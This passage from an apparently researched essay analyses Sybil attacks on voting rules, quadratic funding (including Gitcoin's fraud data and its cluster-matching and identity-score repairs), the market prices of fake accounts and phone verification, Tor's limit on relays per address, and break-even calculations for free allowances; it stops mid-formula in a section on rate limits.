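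When there are three options, the most responsive version of this rule always draws a pair of them. If every voter ranks A first, A still wins only two thirds of the time, because it can't win when the rule draws the other two. If just one voter in a million ranks A last instead, A's chance drops to one third, the same as if nobody had voted. The randomness makes the rule safe only because it leaves the votes with almost no influence on the result.

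An exception arises when people vote on several proposals at once and their opinion of each does not depend on which others pass. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe rules that adopt a proposal if at least one voter supports it, or only if every voter does. Extra names are useless because one vote is already enough to pass a proposal under the first rule or block it under the second. Such rules might suit a small group deciding which books to order, but they would be a poor way to decide anything that a malicious stranger might want to pass or block.

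### When an extra identity has a price

These results assume that a false name is free. Suppose instead that each extra identity costs k, a unit of weight is worth v to the attacker, and no identity can have more than c units. An attacker who has filled one identity and has enough weight left to fill another gains v·c from the second and pays k for it. The cap therefore stops splitting only if k is at least v·c.

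For example, suppose a concert hall sells at most four tickets to each account, and a reseller makes £30 on every ticket. Each extra account lets him make another £120. If an account costs £10, a reseller who wants 40 tickets will open nine extra accounts for £90 and make £1,080 on the 36 extra tickets. The cap adds only £2.50 to the cost of each extra ticket. It would stop him only if an account cost at least £120.

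Lowering the cap makes it easier to enforce, because each extra account is then worth less. The highest cap that works is k/v, the cost of an extra account divided by the value of an extra ticket. Here that is a third of a ticket, so even a limit of one ticket per account would fail. If an account cost £50, a cap of one would work, but it would also stop honest couples from buying two tickets together.

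An attacker may not use the whole allowance of his last identity. At £50 an account, with the cap still at four, a reseller who wants five tickets will not open a second account, because the fifth ticket would earn him only £30. He will open one if he wants six, since the two extra tickets would earn him £60. The cost also has to be spread over the life of the account. A £10 account that he can use for ten concerts costs him £1 per concert. A designer should therefore compare the gain with the cost for the attacker who values the weight most and gets identities most cheaply.

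Raising k also raises the cost for people who use only one identity. The system can't tell a person's first identity from their second, so a fee meant for the second applies to the first as well. An honest customer who needs one ticket pays the same £10 that a reseller pays for each identity. The cost can be limited to extra identities if the first is something everyone already has for another reason, such as an email account.

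Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, make this assumption about voting. Each voter's first vote is free and each further vote costs k, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to them. If winning is worth £100 and another vote costs £15, then k is 0.15. For two options, they found the rule that follows the majority as closely as possible without rewarding extra votes. An option with all the votes wins outright. Otherwise, the leading option wins with probability

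½ + k × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. With k = 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance of winning, two votes give 80%, three give 95%, and four make victory certain. An additional vote never raises the chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points, so it is never worth more than it costs. In terms of the earlier condition, the rule reduces v until it no longer exceeds k.

As the number of voters grows, the chance that this rule picks the majority's choice approaches 100%, because close results become rarer. But the electorate may have to be very large if votes are cheap. With k = 0.001, an option needs a lead of 500 votes to be certain of winning. If 10,000 people vote independently and each is equally likely to choose either option, the lead will typically be around 100 votes, which gives the leading option only about a 60% chance of winning.

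The designer only needs to know a price below which nobody can get another vote, not the exact price each voter pays. Collusion is a more serious problem. Suppose two people support each option and an extra vote costs k = 0.15. Neither supporter of A gains by buying a vote alone, because it costs exactly what it is worth. But if both buy one, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each pays 0.15 for an improvement worth 0.30.

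Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that withstands such groups. It must give each additional vote less effect as more supporters could share its cost. With k = 0.1, even if two thirds of a very large electorate prefer A, this rule picks the other option at least 40% of the time. Identity costs can therefore restore something close to majority voting when people act alone, but they are far less effective when people share those costs.

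### Using outside information

If a system knows which identities belong to the same entity, it can add up their holdings and apply f to the total. Splitting then has no effect under any formula, even one that favors small holders. Partial knowledge also helps. Suppose the concert hall catches a fraction d of the reseller's extra accounts and cancels their tickets with a full refund. He still gains on average if (1 − d) × £120 exceeds the £10 he pays for each account, so the hall would have to catch about 92% of the extra accounts to make splitting unprofitable.

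With a penalty, the hall doesn't need to catch as many accounts. If the reseller also loses a £200 deposit each time the hall catches an account, catching 35% is enough. Maryland's oath worked in a similar way, by adding the risk of a perjury charge to each use of a nominee. But a larger penalty does more harm to honest people whom the hall wrongly links, such as flatmates who share an address and a payment card.

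Reputation systems can use a different kind of outside information: whom a particular user already trusts. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that certain asymmetric functions are safe, including some that treat trust as a flow through a network. Suppose Ann trusts Bob up to ten points, and Bob vouches for 1,000 identities that he secretly controls. If all trust from Ann to these identities must pass through Bob, they can receive at most ten points in total, however many there are. This limit holds even if Ann doesn't know that Bob controls them.

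However, someone who has never dealt with Bob will calculate different scores for the same identities. Anyone who wants a single public ranking for a website has to choose whose trust to start from, and every user then relies on that choice.

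## Quadratic voting and quadratic funding when one person holds many accounts

Quadratic voting and quadratic funding are well-known schemes for group decisions. The first settles questions, and the second divides money among projects. Both are meant to measure how much people care about something, which a head count cannot do. Both rely on the square root, even though it rewards splitting any amount across several accounts.

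In quadratic voting, each voter has a budget of credits to spend across several questions. Casting n votes on a question costs n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and three cost 9. Each additional vote costs more than the last (the tenth alone costs 19 credits), so a voter stops buying when the next vote is worth less to her than the credits it costs. Someone who cares twice as much about the result will buy about twice as many votes.

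A person with one account has to spend 10,000 credits to cast 100 votes. With 100 accounts, she can buy one vote with each and spend only 100 credits. If each account also comes with its own budget of 100 credits, she can cast ten votes on a question with one account and 1,000 votes with 100 accounts.

Some online organisations, known as DAOs, let members vote with tokens they have bought. Opening another account brings no new tokens, but a member who puts one token in each of many accounts gets votes in proportion to her tokens, as if there were no square root. The title of *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a paper on voting in DAOs, is a fair summary of this effect. A concave rule, such as the square root, gives less for each extra unit.

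### How quadratic funding works

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, extended the idea to donations. A sponsor wants to support useful projects but doesn't know which ones deserve it, so she lets the public's gifts guide her money. If donors give a project c₁, c₂, and so on, the project should receive

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

The sponsor pays the match, which is F minus what the donors gave. If one person gives $100, F is $100 and there is no match. If 100 people give $1 each, F is 100², or $10,000, and the match is $9,900.

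Multiplying out the square shows that the match is the sum of 2√(ab) over every pair of donors, where a and b are their gifts. Two gifts of $1 add $2, and 100 donors make 4,950 pairs, while a single donor makes none. An attacker who splits $100 evenly across 100 accounts can therefore raise the match from $0 to $9,900, and if the project is his own, he also gets the $100 back.

The formula gives groups so much money because it is meant to stop free-riding. Suppose another dollar spent on a piece of free software is worth two cents to each of its 100 users. Together they would gain $2, but no user will pay a dollar to gain two cents. Under quadratic funding, if all 100 have given equal amounts, another dollar from any one of them raises the project's funding by about $100. That increase is worth $2 to her, so she gives the dollar.

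The same reasoning gives the right total. Let S be the sum of the square roots of the donations. A small additional gift from a donor who has given c raises funding by S/√c times the gift, so she stops giving when another dollar of funding is worth √c/S dollars to her. Across all donors, these values add up to exactly one dollar, so the project should get no more.

The proof assumes that donors act separately and care only about their own benefit, that the sponsor can pay whatever the formula requires, and that the organiser can tell one person from another. Buterin and colleagues state the last assumption explicitly. They call collusion and fraud the scheme's "central vulnerabilities" and warn that without control of fraud it "will immediately become a money pump for the first fraudster to come along". They propose identity verification, backed by audits of small groups that receive large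 matches and by penalties much larger than the gain from fraud.

The paper's example probably understates the danger. In it, a sponsor with limited money pays only a tenth of the amount the formula gives. Someone who poses as 20 donors and gives x dollars under each name pays 20x and gets back 40x, and the paper puts the break-even point at about ten names. But in the limited version of the scheme that the paper defines, the project also keeps nine tenths of the direct gifts. The fraudster would therefore get back 58x, and would profit from the second name onwards.

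### Who pays when the pool is fixed

Real sponsors set a budget. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that has used quadratic funding since 2018, mainly for open-source software, usually has between $50,000 and $200,000 to distribute per round, according to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025). Gitcoin calculates each project's match with the formula, then scales all the matches up or down by the same factor so that they add up to the budget.

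Suppose the pool is $10,000 and the formula gives the honest projects $89,100 in total. The attacker's $9,900 brings the sum to $99,000, so he gets a tenth of the pool, or $1,000. The sponsor spends $10,000 either way, so the whole loss falls on the honest projects, which each receive 10% less than they would have without him.

The attacker can still take nearly all of a fixed pool. If he gives $100 from each account instead of $1, his match under the formula rises to $990,000 and his share of the pool to 92%. He needs $10,000 for the length of the round, but it goes to his own project. Vitalik Buterin pointed out in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* that two accounts are enough to take almost the whole pool if the gifts are large enough.

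Most Gitcoin rounds also cap the share of the pool that one project can receive. This cap has the same weakness as a cap on a shareholder's votes. If each of the 100 accounts gives 50 cents to each of two projects, the two matches still total $9,900, so the attacker loses nothing by splitting his project in two. But Gitcoin's staff and volunteers vet projects by hand, which makes a false project harder to create than a false donor.

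### Limiting what a pair of donors can earn

Buterin's post proposes a repair that works on the pairs. It treats the amount that two donors give to the same projects as evidence that they are coordinating, and reduces their match accordingly. For each pair, the organiser takes the square root of the product of their gifts to each project and adds these up over all the projects in the round. Call the sum T. The formula then multiplies the pair's match by

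M / (M + T),

where M is an amount that the organiser chooses. If M is $1 and each of the 100 accounts gives $1 to one project, T is 1 for every pair, so the match falls by half, to $4,950.

The repair does much more against large gifts. However much two accounts give, their match can't exceed 2M. With M at $1, 100 accounts that give $100 each draw a match of $9,802 instead of $990,000. Dividing the gifts among several projects doesn't help the attacker, because T covers all of them. But the ceiling for k accounts is k(k − 1)M, which grows with the square of their number. Doubling the accounts to 200 raises the ceiling from $9,900 to $39,800.

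### Discounting donors from the same cluster

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, tried to make quadratic funding resist collusion by taking account of donors' social groups. Gitcoin has used a later version of this approach, usually called cluster matching, since late 2023. Cluster matching calculates the match from pairs of groups instead of pairs of donors. For two groups g and h, the organiser adds up the project's gifts from people in g but not h, then those from people in h but not g. If the totals are A and B, the pair of groups adds 2√(AB) to the match. If a donor belongs to several groups, the organiser divides her gift among them using weights that add up to one.

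Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it used their donations to define the groups. Each donor belongs to the group of every project she gives to, weighted by the share of her giving that went to that project. In the basic attack, all 100 accounts give only to the attacker's project, so they are all in one group. Nobody outside that group has given to the project, so the match is zero.

He can get some of the match back by making the accounts look different. Suppose each account gives 50 cents to his project and 50 cents to another project, a different one for each account. The accounts now also belong to 100 separate groups. Within each group, a 50-cent gift counts at half weight, or 25 cents, so every pair of groups adds 50 cents to the match. The 4,950 pairs produce a match of $2,475. This costs him the $50 he gave to other people's projects, and the round must include at least 100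 of those projects. If there were only ten, he could get no more than $225, and spreading the same money over more accounts would not raise that limit.

Token gifts to other projects achieve little, since the match is only $98 if each account gives 99 cents to his project and one cent elsewhere. An earlier version, which Gitcoin tried and dropped, would have been much easier to exploit. It grouped two donors together only if they supported exactly the same projects, so he could have put each account in its own group by having each give a cent to a different project. That would have restored almost the full match.

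However, cluster matching has no ceiling like the pairwise formula's. If the disguised accounts give 100 times as much, they draw 100 times the match. The designers' first attempt did restrain large groups by taking further square roots, but Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that this affected nearly every gift. Projects ended up with such similar amounts that organisers couldn't see how the good ones were being favored.

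The same repair can also work for quadratic voting, because the number of votes is the square root of what the funding formula would pay out on the same credits. When 100 accounts from one group spend one credit each, cluster matching adds nothing to their 100 credits, so together they get ten votes, the same as one account spending 100 credits.

### Weighting donors by identity score

A third repair gives more weight to donors who have done more to show that they are real. Under the rules in Gitcoin's *Defending Quadratic Funding in Grants Round 10 and Beyond*, a new user's gifts drew 50% of the normal match. Users could raise this by linking social media accounts or passing other checks, up to 150% in later rounds.

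If all 100 false accounts stay at the minimum, their match is $4,950. If they all reach the maximum, it is $14,850, more than they would get without weighting. The scores can at most make a false account count a third as much as a verified one. Because the match grows with the square of the number of accounts, 173 unverified accounts draw as much as 100 verified ones. A stricter organiser could give unverified accounts no match, and the attacker would then have to pass the check 100 times.

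The table shows the match under each formula before any scaling to a fixed pool. M is $1 in the pairwise row, and the round has 100 other projects in the last cluster row.

| Formula | 100 accounts, $1 each | 100 accounts, $100 each | 200 accounts, $1 each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain quadratic funding | $9,900 | $990,000 | $39,800 |
| Pairwise limit | $4,950 | $9,802 | $19,900 |
| Cluster matching, one project | $0 | $0 | $0 |
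| Cluster matching, disguised accounts | $2,475 | $247,500 | $4,950 |
| Identity score of 50% | $4,950 | $495,000 | $19,900 |

The repairs also reduce the match for honest projects, so a smaller figure does not always mean a smaller share of a fixed pool.

### Real people who act together

Pairwise limits and cluster matching use only data on who gave what. If a hundred real supporters each give $1 to one project and nothing to any other, the project gets the same match as it would from a hundred false accounts giving the same way. Both repairs therefore reduce the gains from coordination as well as from false accounts, but they also penalize people who simply agree. In the discussion under Buterin's post, one reader objected that people who care about the climate and support every climate project would lose most of their match. Buterin replied that close-knit groups already have ways to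 raise money among themselves and need the subsidy less. This answer is reasonable for a village or a club but less convincing for strangers who share a cause.

Identity scores can reduce the weight of false accounts, but they do nothing about real people who coordinate, because each of them can pass the checks.

Real conspirators have to worry that members will cheat the group, while one person with 100 false accounts does not. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each put $1,000 into a sham project and share the proceeds equally, so that each gets back $10,000. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and reduces his own payout by only $199. Everyone has the same temptation, so the group may collapse unless it can watch its members. Paying people outright to donate is a separate problem, because the organiser can make each payment depend on the gift.

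*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) found a significant amount of reciprocal backing at Gitcoin, in which contributors supported each other's projects. This is some evidence that they traded gifts to raise their matches, although people in the same field might also support one another because they like each other's work.

### What happened at Gitcoin

Gitcoin looked for false accounts during and after each round and removed their influence on the match, a step it called "squelching". The table covers its rounds from 2021 and 2022, with counts from Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report*. The last column shows the estimated share of users who were Sybils, based on human review.

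| Round | Donors | Accounts squelched | Share squelched | Estimated Sybil share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GR11 | 16,597 | 853 | 5% | 6% |
| GR12 | 27,260 | 8,100 | 30% | 16% |
| GR13 | 16,651 | 2,071 | 12% | 14% |
| GR14 | 44,736 | 16,073 | 36% | 22% |
| GR15 | 39,758 | 9,176 | 23% | – |

A machine-learning model and fixed rules produced most of the flags. To check them, Gitcoin paid people to judge random samples of accounts, then compared the number of accounts flagged with the number of Sybils the samples implied. Bernardineli (2021), in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11*, estimated that the process caught about 83% of the Sybils in GR11, with a range from 57% to 100%. The reviewers could also be wrong, because they judged accounts by their behavior and could not see who owned them.

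According to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, the system flagged 16,073 accounts as Sybils in GR14, but the estimate from samples was about 9,900. If the estimate was right, at least 6,000 honest accounts lost their influence, even if the system caught every false one. The brief attributes the excess partly to a cut in human reviews, from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000, which saved about $14,000 but left the model relying too heavily on the fixed rules.

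Many of the false accounts in GR14 belonged to people who were "airdrop farming", giving small sums from many accounts in the hope that the projects would later hand out free tokens to their donors. These people were not trying to take money from the matching pool, but their donations affected the match in the same way as those of people who were. An organiser who estimates the threat only from what an attacker could take from the pool will overlook airdrop farmers.

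Gitcoin's estimates of the money at stake vary widely. It first used "fraud tax" to mean money it chose to add to the pool so that no project received less than it expected. Bernardineli put this at $5,787 for GR11, or 0.6% of a $950,000 pool. Gitcoin later used the term for fraud it had prevented, and reported $879,000 for GR14 and $285,000 for GR15. The three figures may not measure the same thing, so they are a poor guide to how fast the problem grew.

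When Gitcoin removed the flagged accounts from GR15, 26 projects lost more than $1,000, 68 gained more than $1,000, and another 168 gained between $100 and $1,000. We would expect this pattern if a few projects had been drawing money from many others. Investigators also found a ring of 33 projects that together had about $250,000 in matching, so vetting had not kept out false projects.

Identity scores did little to separate suspected Sybils from other users in that round. *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* reports that 58% of the squelched users held a Gitcoin Passport, a collection of "stamps" for linked accounts and other evidence of identity. About 20,000 people used a Passport in the round. If all of them were donors, only about 48% of the users who were not squelched had one, so suspected Sybils were slightly more likely than other users to have a Passport. Most Passport holders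 had linked accounts that took little effort to create. Almost all had a Facebook account, for example, but fewer than two in five had one with a profile picture.

Gitcoin then changed both the formula and the checks. Miller and colleagues report that 32 of the 38 rounds since late 2023 used cluster matching or a blend of it with the plain formula. All eight volunteer organisers they interviewed thought cluster matching distributed money better, although half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. One said it penalised donors who had independently agreed on which projects were good. This is weak evidence about security, because one of the paper's authors worked part-time at Gitcoin while designing the formula, and preventing Sybil attacks was not the formula's main purpose.

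In GG24, its 2025–26 season, Gitcoin let the people running each area choose their own funding method, and only some rounds used quadratic funding. Two rounds for open-source software, held in late 2025, combined cluster matching with a minimum identity score. According to *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, a donor's gifts were matched only if they were worth more than $1 and the donor had either more than 15 Passport stamps or a score above 50 from a model. The model looks for signs of Sybil behavior in a wallet's public transaction history, according to Gitcoin's *GG22 Results & Recap*.

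The checks still matter because the matching money is much larger than the donations. According to *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, 1,286 donors gave $36,657 to 64 projects, and their gifts decided how to divide $300,000 of matching money. On average, each donor gave less than $30 and directed $233 of matching money. A false account that passed the check might direct much less than that under cluster matching, but it would still be worth creating if it cost only a few dollars.

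## What one more identity costs an attacker

The listed price of a phone check or a server address is a poor estimate of what a false account costs an attacker. He can often use one number or address for several accounts, but he also has other expenses, such as replacing accounts that the service bans. To estimate the cost of an attack, a designer has to add up everything the attacker buys and work out which items he must buy again for each identity.

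### What the attacker pays for

Signing up is nearly free. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues) lists black-market prices from about a decade ago for getting past Google's checks. Human workers solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups, for 70 cents per thousand. Email accounts cost $5 to $8 per thousand. For $250 a month, an attacker could spread traffic over 15,000 to 30,000 internet addresses, or less than two cents each. Accounts that had also passed a phone check cost 10 to 100 times as much as those without one, so the phone number was by far the largest expense.

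Some services give an account little weight until it has existed for a while. Older fake accounts sell for more, according to Surfshark (2026), a company that sells privacy software. But an attacker can age 10,000 accounts as quickly as one, and an idle account ties up almost no money, unlike a false vote at the East India Company. An age requirement therefore mainly stops attackers who didn't plan ahead. For the others, the only added cost is the accounts they lose while they wait.

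Upkeep is what an identity costs after the service has accepted it, and for most accounts it is close to zero. Maleki and colleagues point out in *Beyond Identity Creation* that an attacker can accumulate identities if each has to pass a CAPTCHA or phone check only once. Suppose an attacker spends $100 a month and each account costs 20 cents. If he pays only at sign-up, he gains 500 accounts a month and has 6,000 after a year, but if he must pay for every account each month, he can never hold more than 500. A service can add upkeep by repeating the phone check, because someone who paid for a single verification code may no longer have access to the number. This would also lock out honest people who had changed their number.

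### When several identities share one cost

Identity amortization means spreading the cost of one resource over several identities, so that each costs less than the defender assumes. Maleki and colleagues describe it with three quantities. A resource such as a phone number costs K and can serve up to m identities, and each identity also costs c for things that it can't share, such as its own CAPTCHA. A defender who assumes one number per account expects to charge the attacker K + c each time. If the attacker uses every number fully, he pays only

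K/m + c

per identity. The defender's estimate can be too high by a factor of up to m, and it comes close to m when c is very small. The error can be even larger for a single extra account. An attacker who already owns a number with room to spare pays only c for the next one.

Maleki and colleagues apply the model to Google accounts, using prices from 2013 and 2014 because they knew of no later peer-reviewed study that reported all the necessary prices. A verification code, which opens one account, cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents, and they assume it could open five accounts, because 58% of the abusive accounts in the data shared a phone number with at least four other accounts. The CAPTCHA and email address added 0.57 cents per account. The table shows what 60 accounts would have cost.

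| How the attacker verifies 60 accounts | Phone cost | Other costs | Total | Per account |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 codes at 14 cents | $8.40 | $0.34 | $8.74 | 14.6 cents |
| 12 SIM cards at 42 cents | $5.04 | $0.34 | $5.38 | 9.0 cents |
| 12 SIM cards at 14 cents | $1.68 | $0.34 | $2.02 | 3.4 cents |

A defender who assumed one code per account would have overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 with the more expensive SIM cards and 4.3 with the cheaper ones.

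Market prices from the time are consistent with this. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), the source of the figures, reports on 4,695 Google accounts bought over ten months. The cheapest sold for 8.5 cents each, well below the 14.6 cents that an account with its own code would have cost to make, so the sellers must have shared numbers between accounts or found something cheaper than a code. Many sellers used free internet phone numbers, and account prices fell by 30–40% while this was common. Prices recovered after Google penalised sign-ups through the providers that attackers abused most.

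### Raising the price or limiting the sharing

A service might respond by making codes more expensive, perhaps by rejecting the cheapest kinds of number. This does little good if the attacker doesn't buy codes. When a SIM card costs 42 cents and serves five accounts, his phone cost is 8.4 cents per account, which is less than the 14 cents he would pay for a code. Raising the price of a code to 15 cents therefore costs him nothing. Someone who needs only one account still finds a code cheaper than a SIM card and pays the full increase.

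Raising the price of a SIM card by a cent adds 12 cents to the attacker's cost for 60 accounts, or a fifth of a cent per account. A cost that can't be shared between accounts works better. If each sign-up takes an extra cent's worth of effort, the attacker pays 60 cents more, but an honest user also pays a cent more. Maleki and colleagues calculate that reducing the defender's error from a factor of 1.6 to 1.2 in this way would raise the cost of an honest account from 14.6 to 33.6 cents.

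A limit on accounts per number raises the attacker's total more and leaves the price of a single account unchanged. With a limit of four, the attacker needs 15 SIM cards and pays $1.26 more. With a limit of three, he needs 20 and his total returns to $8.74, as if he had bought a code for every account. Three is the right limit here because three codes cost 42 cents, the same as one SIM card. In general, a designer can find the limit by dividing the price of the shared resource by the price of the cheapest way to verify one account, and rounding down.

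A stricter limit alone would not raise the attacker's cost any further, because he would switch to codes. But with a limit of one account per number, a one-cent increase in the price of a code would cost him 60 cents, because he would no longer have a cheaper alternative.

The model is less realistic about honest users. Most of them already own a phone and will never buy a code, so a higher price mainly hurts people who don't have their own number. A limit can hurt them too, because three accounts per number may be too few for a family that shares a phone. Google's *Verify your account* confirms that there is a limit per phone number, without giving the figure, and says that people who reach it can use a friend's or relative's number.

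Each service can also limit accounts only on its own platform. Suppose an attacker uses one 42-cent SIM card to open three accounts on each of 50 services, staying within every service's limit. He gets 150 accounts for about 0.3 cents each. Anton Dek, a Cambridge researcher who studies this market, says that sellers recover the cost of a SIM card on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from a long list of other platforms. A small service that copies a large one's phone check may therefore get much less protection from it.

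### Tor's limit on relays per address

Tor, an anonymity network, sends its users' traffic through relays, which are servers that volunteers run. It used to accept only two relays per internet address, to stop one person from cheaply running a large share of them. It raised the limit to four in February 2023 and to eight at the end of June.

Tor had good reasons to raise the limit. Its software could not make full use of a modern processor, so operators with powerful servers had to run several relays on each. *4 relays per IP address are allowed from now (Feb 2023) on* (2023), which announced the first increase, noted that servers could easily handle more than two relays and that IPv4 addresses, the older type, were scarce and expensive. Some operators had asked for a limit of 32. They argued in *Increase the amount of allowed relays per IP address to 8* that the restriction made contributing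 to the network significantly more expensive and was out of proportion to its benefits. In *8 relays pers IP address are allowed from now*, Georg (2023) describes the limit of eight as a stopgap until new software is ready.

Maleki and colleagues estimate how much the change reduced the number of addresses an attacker needed. They look at the relays that act as directories for hidden services, which are websites that conceal their location. These relays all count equally, whatever their speed. There were 2,814 of them just before the first increase, so by the threshold formula an attacker who wanted a quarter of the total would have needed 938 relays. That would have taken 469 addresses under the limit of two relays per address, 235 under the limit of four, and 118 under the limit of eight.

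The saving depends on the ratio of an address's price to the cost of running a relay, which nobody has documented. If the two are equal, the attack costs 25% less under the limit of eight than under the limit of two. The saving rises to 54% if an address costs five times as much as running a relay, and to 68% if it costs twenty times as much. Across all the ratios considered, the saving ranges from 8% to 72%. When addresses are scarcer, the higher limit helps honest operators more, but it also saves the attacker more.

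The network also grew to about 4,340 directory relays by late August, so an attacker needed more relays to make up a quarter of it. At that size, the attack under the new limit would cost 16% more than the original one if an address and a relay cost the same, but 28% less if an address cost five times as much as a relay. These figures come from a model and don't apply to the roles that Tor assigns in proportion to bandwidth. Maleki and colleagues found no evidence that anyone exploited the change.

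### Current prices

The best current source on phone verification is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks what sellers charge to verify a new account by text message. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index's designers found seventeen sellers, looked closely at the ten with the most web traffic, and chose five. They wanted sellers who published both their prices and stock. The first version, in July 2024, covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions. The index averages asking prices and gives more weight to sellers with more verifications on offer, so a large stock that nobody buys can still affect the average.

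The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of verifying an online account in the year to July 2025, using the data behind *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). Verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. It cost 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. At the American price, an attacker could verify 5,000 accounts for $1,300. In a group with 10,000 honest members, those accounts would have a third of the votes.

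Japan's high price protects a service only if the service requires Japanese numbers. A Facebook account registered in Russia can comment on an American election, and few readers will notice, so the attacker can register wherever it is cheapest. The average price worldwide was 8 cents for Meta, which owns Facebook, and 10 cents for X. WhatsApp and Telegram show a user's phone number, which reveals its country, and their average prices were higher, at $1.02 and 89 cents. In the month before 61 national elections, local prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers suspect that influence campaigns increased the demand for local numbers. They found no link between elections and prices for platforms that hide the country of registration.

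When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If an attacker also has to pay for failures, at 26 cents per attempt, each success costs $1.24 at the lower rate and about 29 cents at the higher one. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Platforms block many virtual numbers, but they find it hard to tell a seller's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

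Maleki and colleagues also put COTSI's code prices into their phone example but kept the old SIM prices. With these prices, a limit of one account per number would remove the saving from sharing in the United States. In Britain, the limit could be from one to four, depending on the price of a SIM card. The calculation mixes prices from different decades, so it is only a rough guide to where a service should set its limit today.

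### What bans add to the price

If a service bans half of an attacker's accounts before he can use them, he has to create two for every one he needs. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought fake likes, comments and followers for test posts in late 2025 and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of these accounts, compared with 13% in the 2024 round of the same experiment.

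They also recorded the price of ready-made accounts. The last column below divides that price by the share of accounts that survived.

| Platform | Price (euro cents) | Removed after five weeks | Cost per surviving account (euro cents) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1.0 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7.2 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 7.5 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14.1 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 14.9 |
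| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 25.8 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 1,788 |

An account on X sells for less than a fifth of the price of one on TikTok, but the two cost about the same once bans are included. This assumes that the accounts on sale would be banned as often as those in the experiment, which had been posting fake comments and likes. An attacker who keeps his accounts inactive until he needs them might lose fewer.

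A ban also has to come in time. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all the fake accounts, yet about 70% of the fake activity was still on the site after four weeks. An account that has to last five weeks there costs an attacker nearly €18, while one needed only to leave a like may cost 71.5 cents.

Ready-made Instagram accounts cost less than a tenth of COTSI's average price for verifying one, so a designer who looked up only the price of verification would have overestimated the cost of an account. Perhaps the sellers verified their accounts where it was cheapest, shared phone numbers, or avoided the phone check. Accounts set up to buy advertising cost more than ordinary ones, especially on YouTube, so the designer should look for the price of an account that can do what the attacker needs.

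### A break-even calculation

The attacker's gain can be much smaller than the face value of what he takes. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a reseller that collects accounts with free credits and sells access to AI models through them for 5–15% of the official price. In July 2026 Amazon was offering a $100 sign-up credit for its cloud services. At those rates, the reseller could get $5 to $15 for that credit, which is still far more than a phone verification costs.

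Some designers have published break-even calculations for their own systems. *Fortytwo* (2025), which describes a network of AI models that rank one another's answers, compares the rewards of false identities with the cost of passing entry tests, running the models, and losing standing when the network detects collusion. In simulations, using more than one identity was unprofitable if the entry tests were expensive enough and the collusion penalty was strong. The penalty applies only when the identities visibly support each other, so a cautious designer would also do the calculation without it.

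For a service that gives every account a free monthly allowance, the attacker's profit per account is

T × (b − u) − (K/m + c).

Here b is what the attacker can earn from one account in a month, u is the account's monthly upkeep, and T is the average number of months before the service bans it, counting accounts banned at once as zero. K, m and c are defined as before. This is the earlier comparison between the gain from an extra identity and its price, with the price split into its parts. For a single-use sign-up bonus, b is the value of the bonus, u is the upkeep until the bonus is used, and T is the share of accounts that survive long enough to use it.

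Suppose a service plans to give each account $10 of AI credit a month. A reseller can sell it for 15% of its face value, so b is $1.50. The cheapest phone number the service accepts costs $1 and works for four accounts. Other sign-up costs are 5 cents per account, upkeep is 10 cents a month, and an account lasts two months on average. The attacker's profit is 2 × ($1.50 − $0.10) − ($0.25 + $0.05), or $2.50 per account. The table shows what would happen if the service changed its rules.

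| Rules | Profit per account |
|---|---:|
| Original plan | $2.50 |
| One account per number | $1.75 |
| Bans after one month on average | $1.10 |
| Both changes | $0.35 |
| Both changes and a $5 allowance | −$0.40 |

To find the largest safe allowance directly, the designer can set the profit to zero and solve for b:

b = u + (K/m + c)/T.

Under the original rules, b is 25 cents a month. Since the attacker gets 15% of the credit's face value, the service could safely give away only $1.67 of credit. With one account per number and bans after a month, b rises to $1.15, and the service could safely give away $7.67.

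An attacker who wants to win a vote has no monthly income to put into the formula. The designer should instead multiply the cost per surviving account by the number of accounts the attacker needs, and compare the total with what winning is worth to the attacker.

The average lifetime T is the hardest number to estimate, because a service knows the lifetimes of only the false accounts it has caught. If false accounts really last four months instead of one, an allowance of $7.67 gives the attacker a profit of $3.15 per account. A designer who is unsure should use the longest plausible lifetime and the lowest prices she can find.

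## Account quotas, rate limits and the detection of linked accounts

A service that gives each account an allowance usually enforces it with a rate limit. A common design is the token bucket. Each account has a counter, the bucket, which holds up to B tokens and gains r tokens a minute until it is full. A request uses one token, and the service refuses requests while the bucket is empty. An account that starts with a full bucket can make at most

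B + rT

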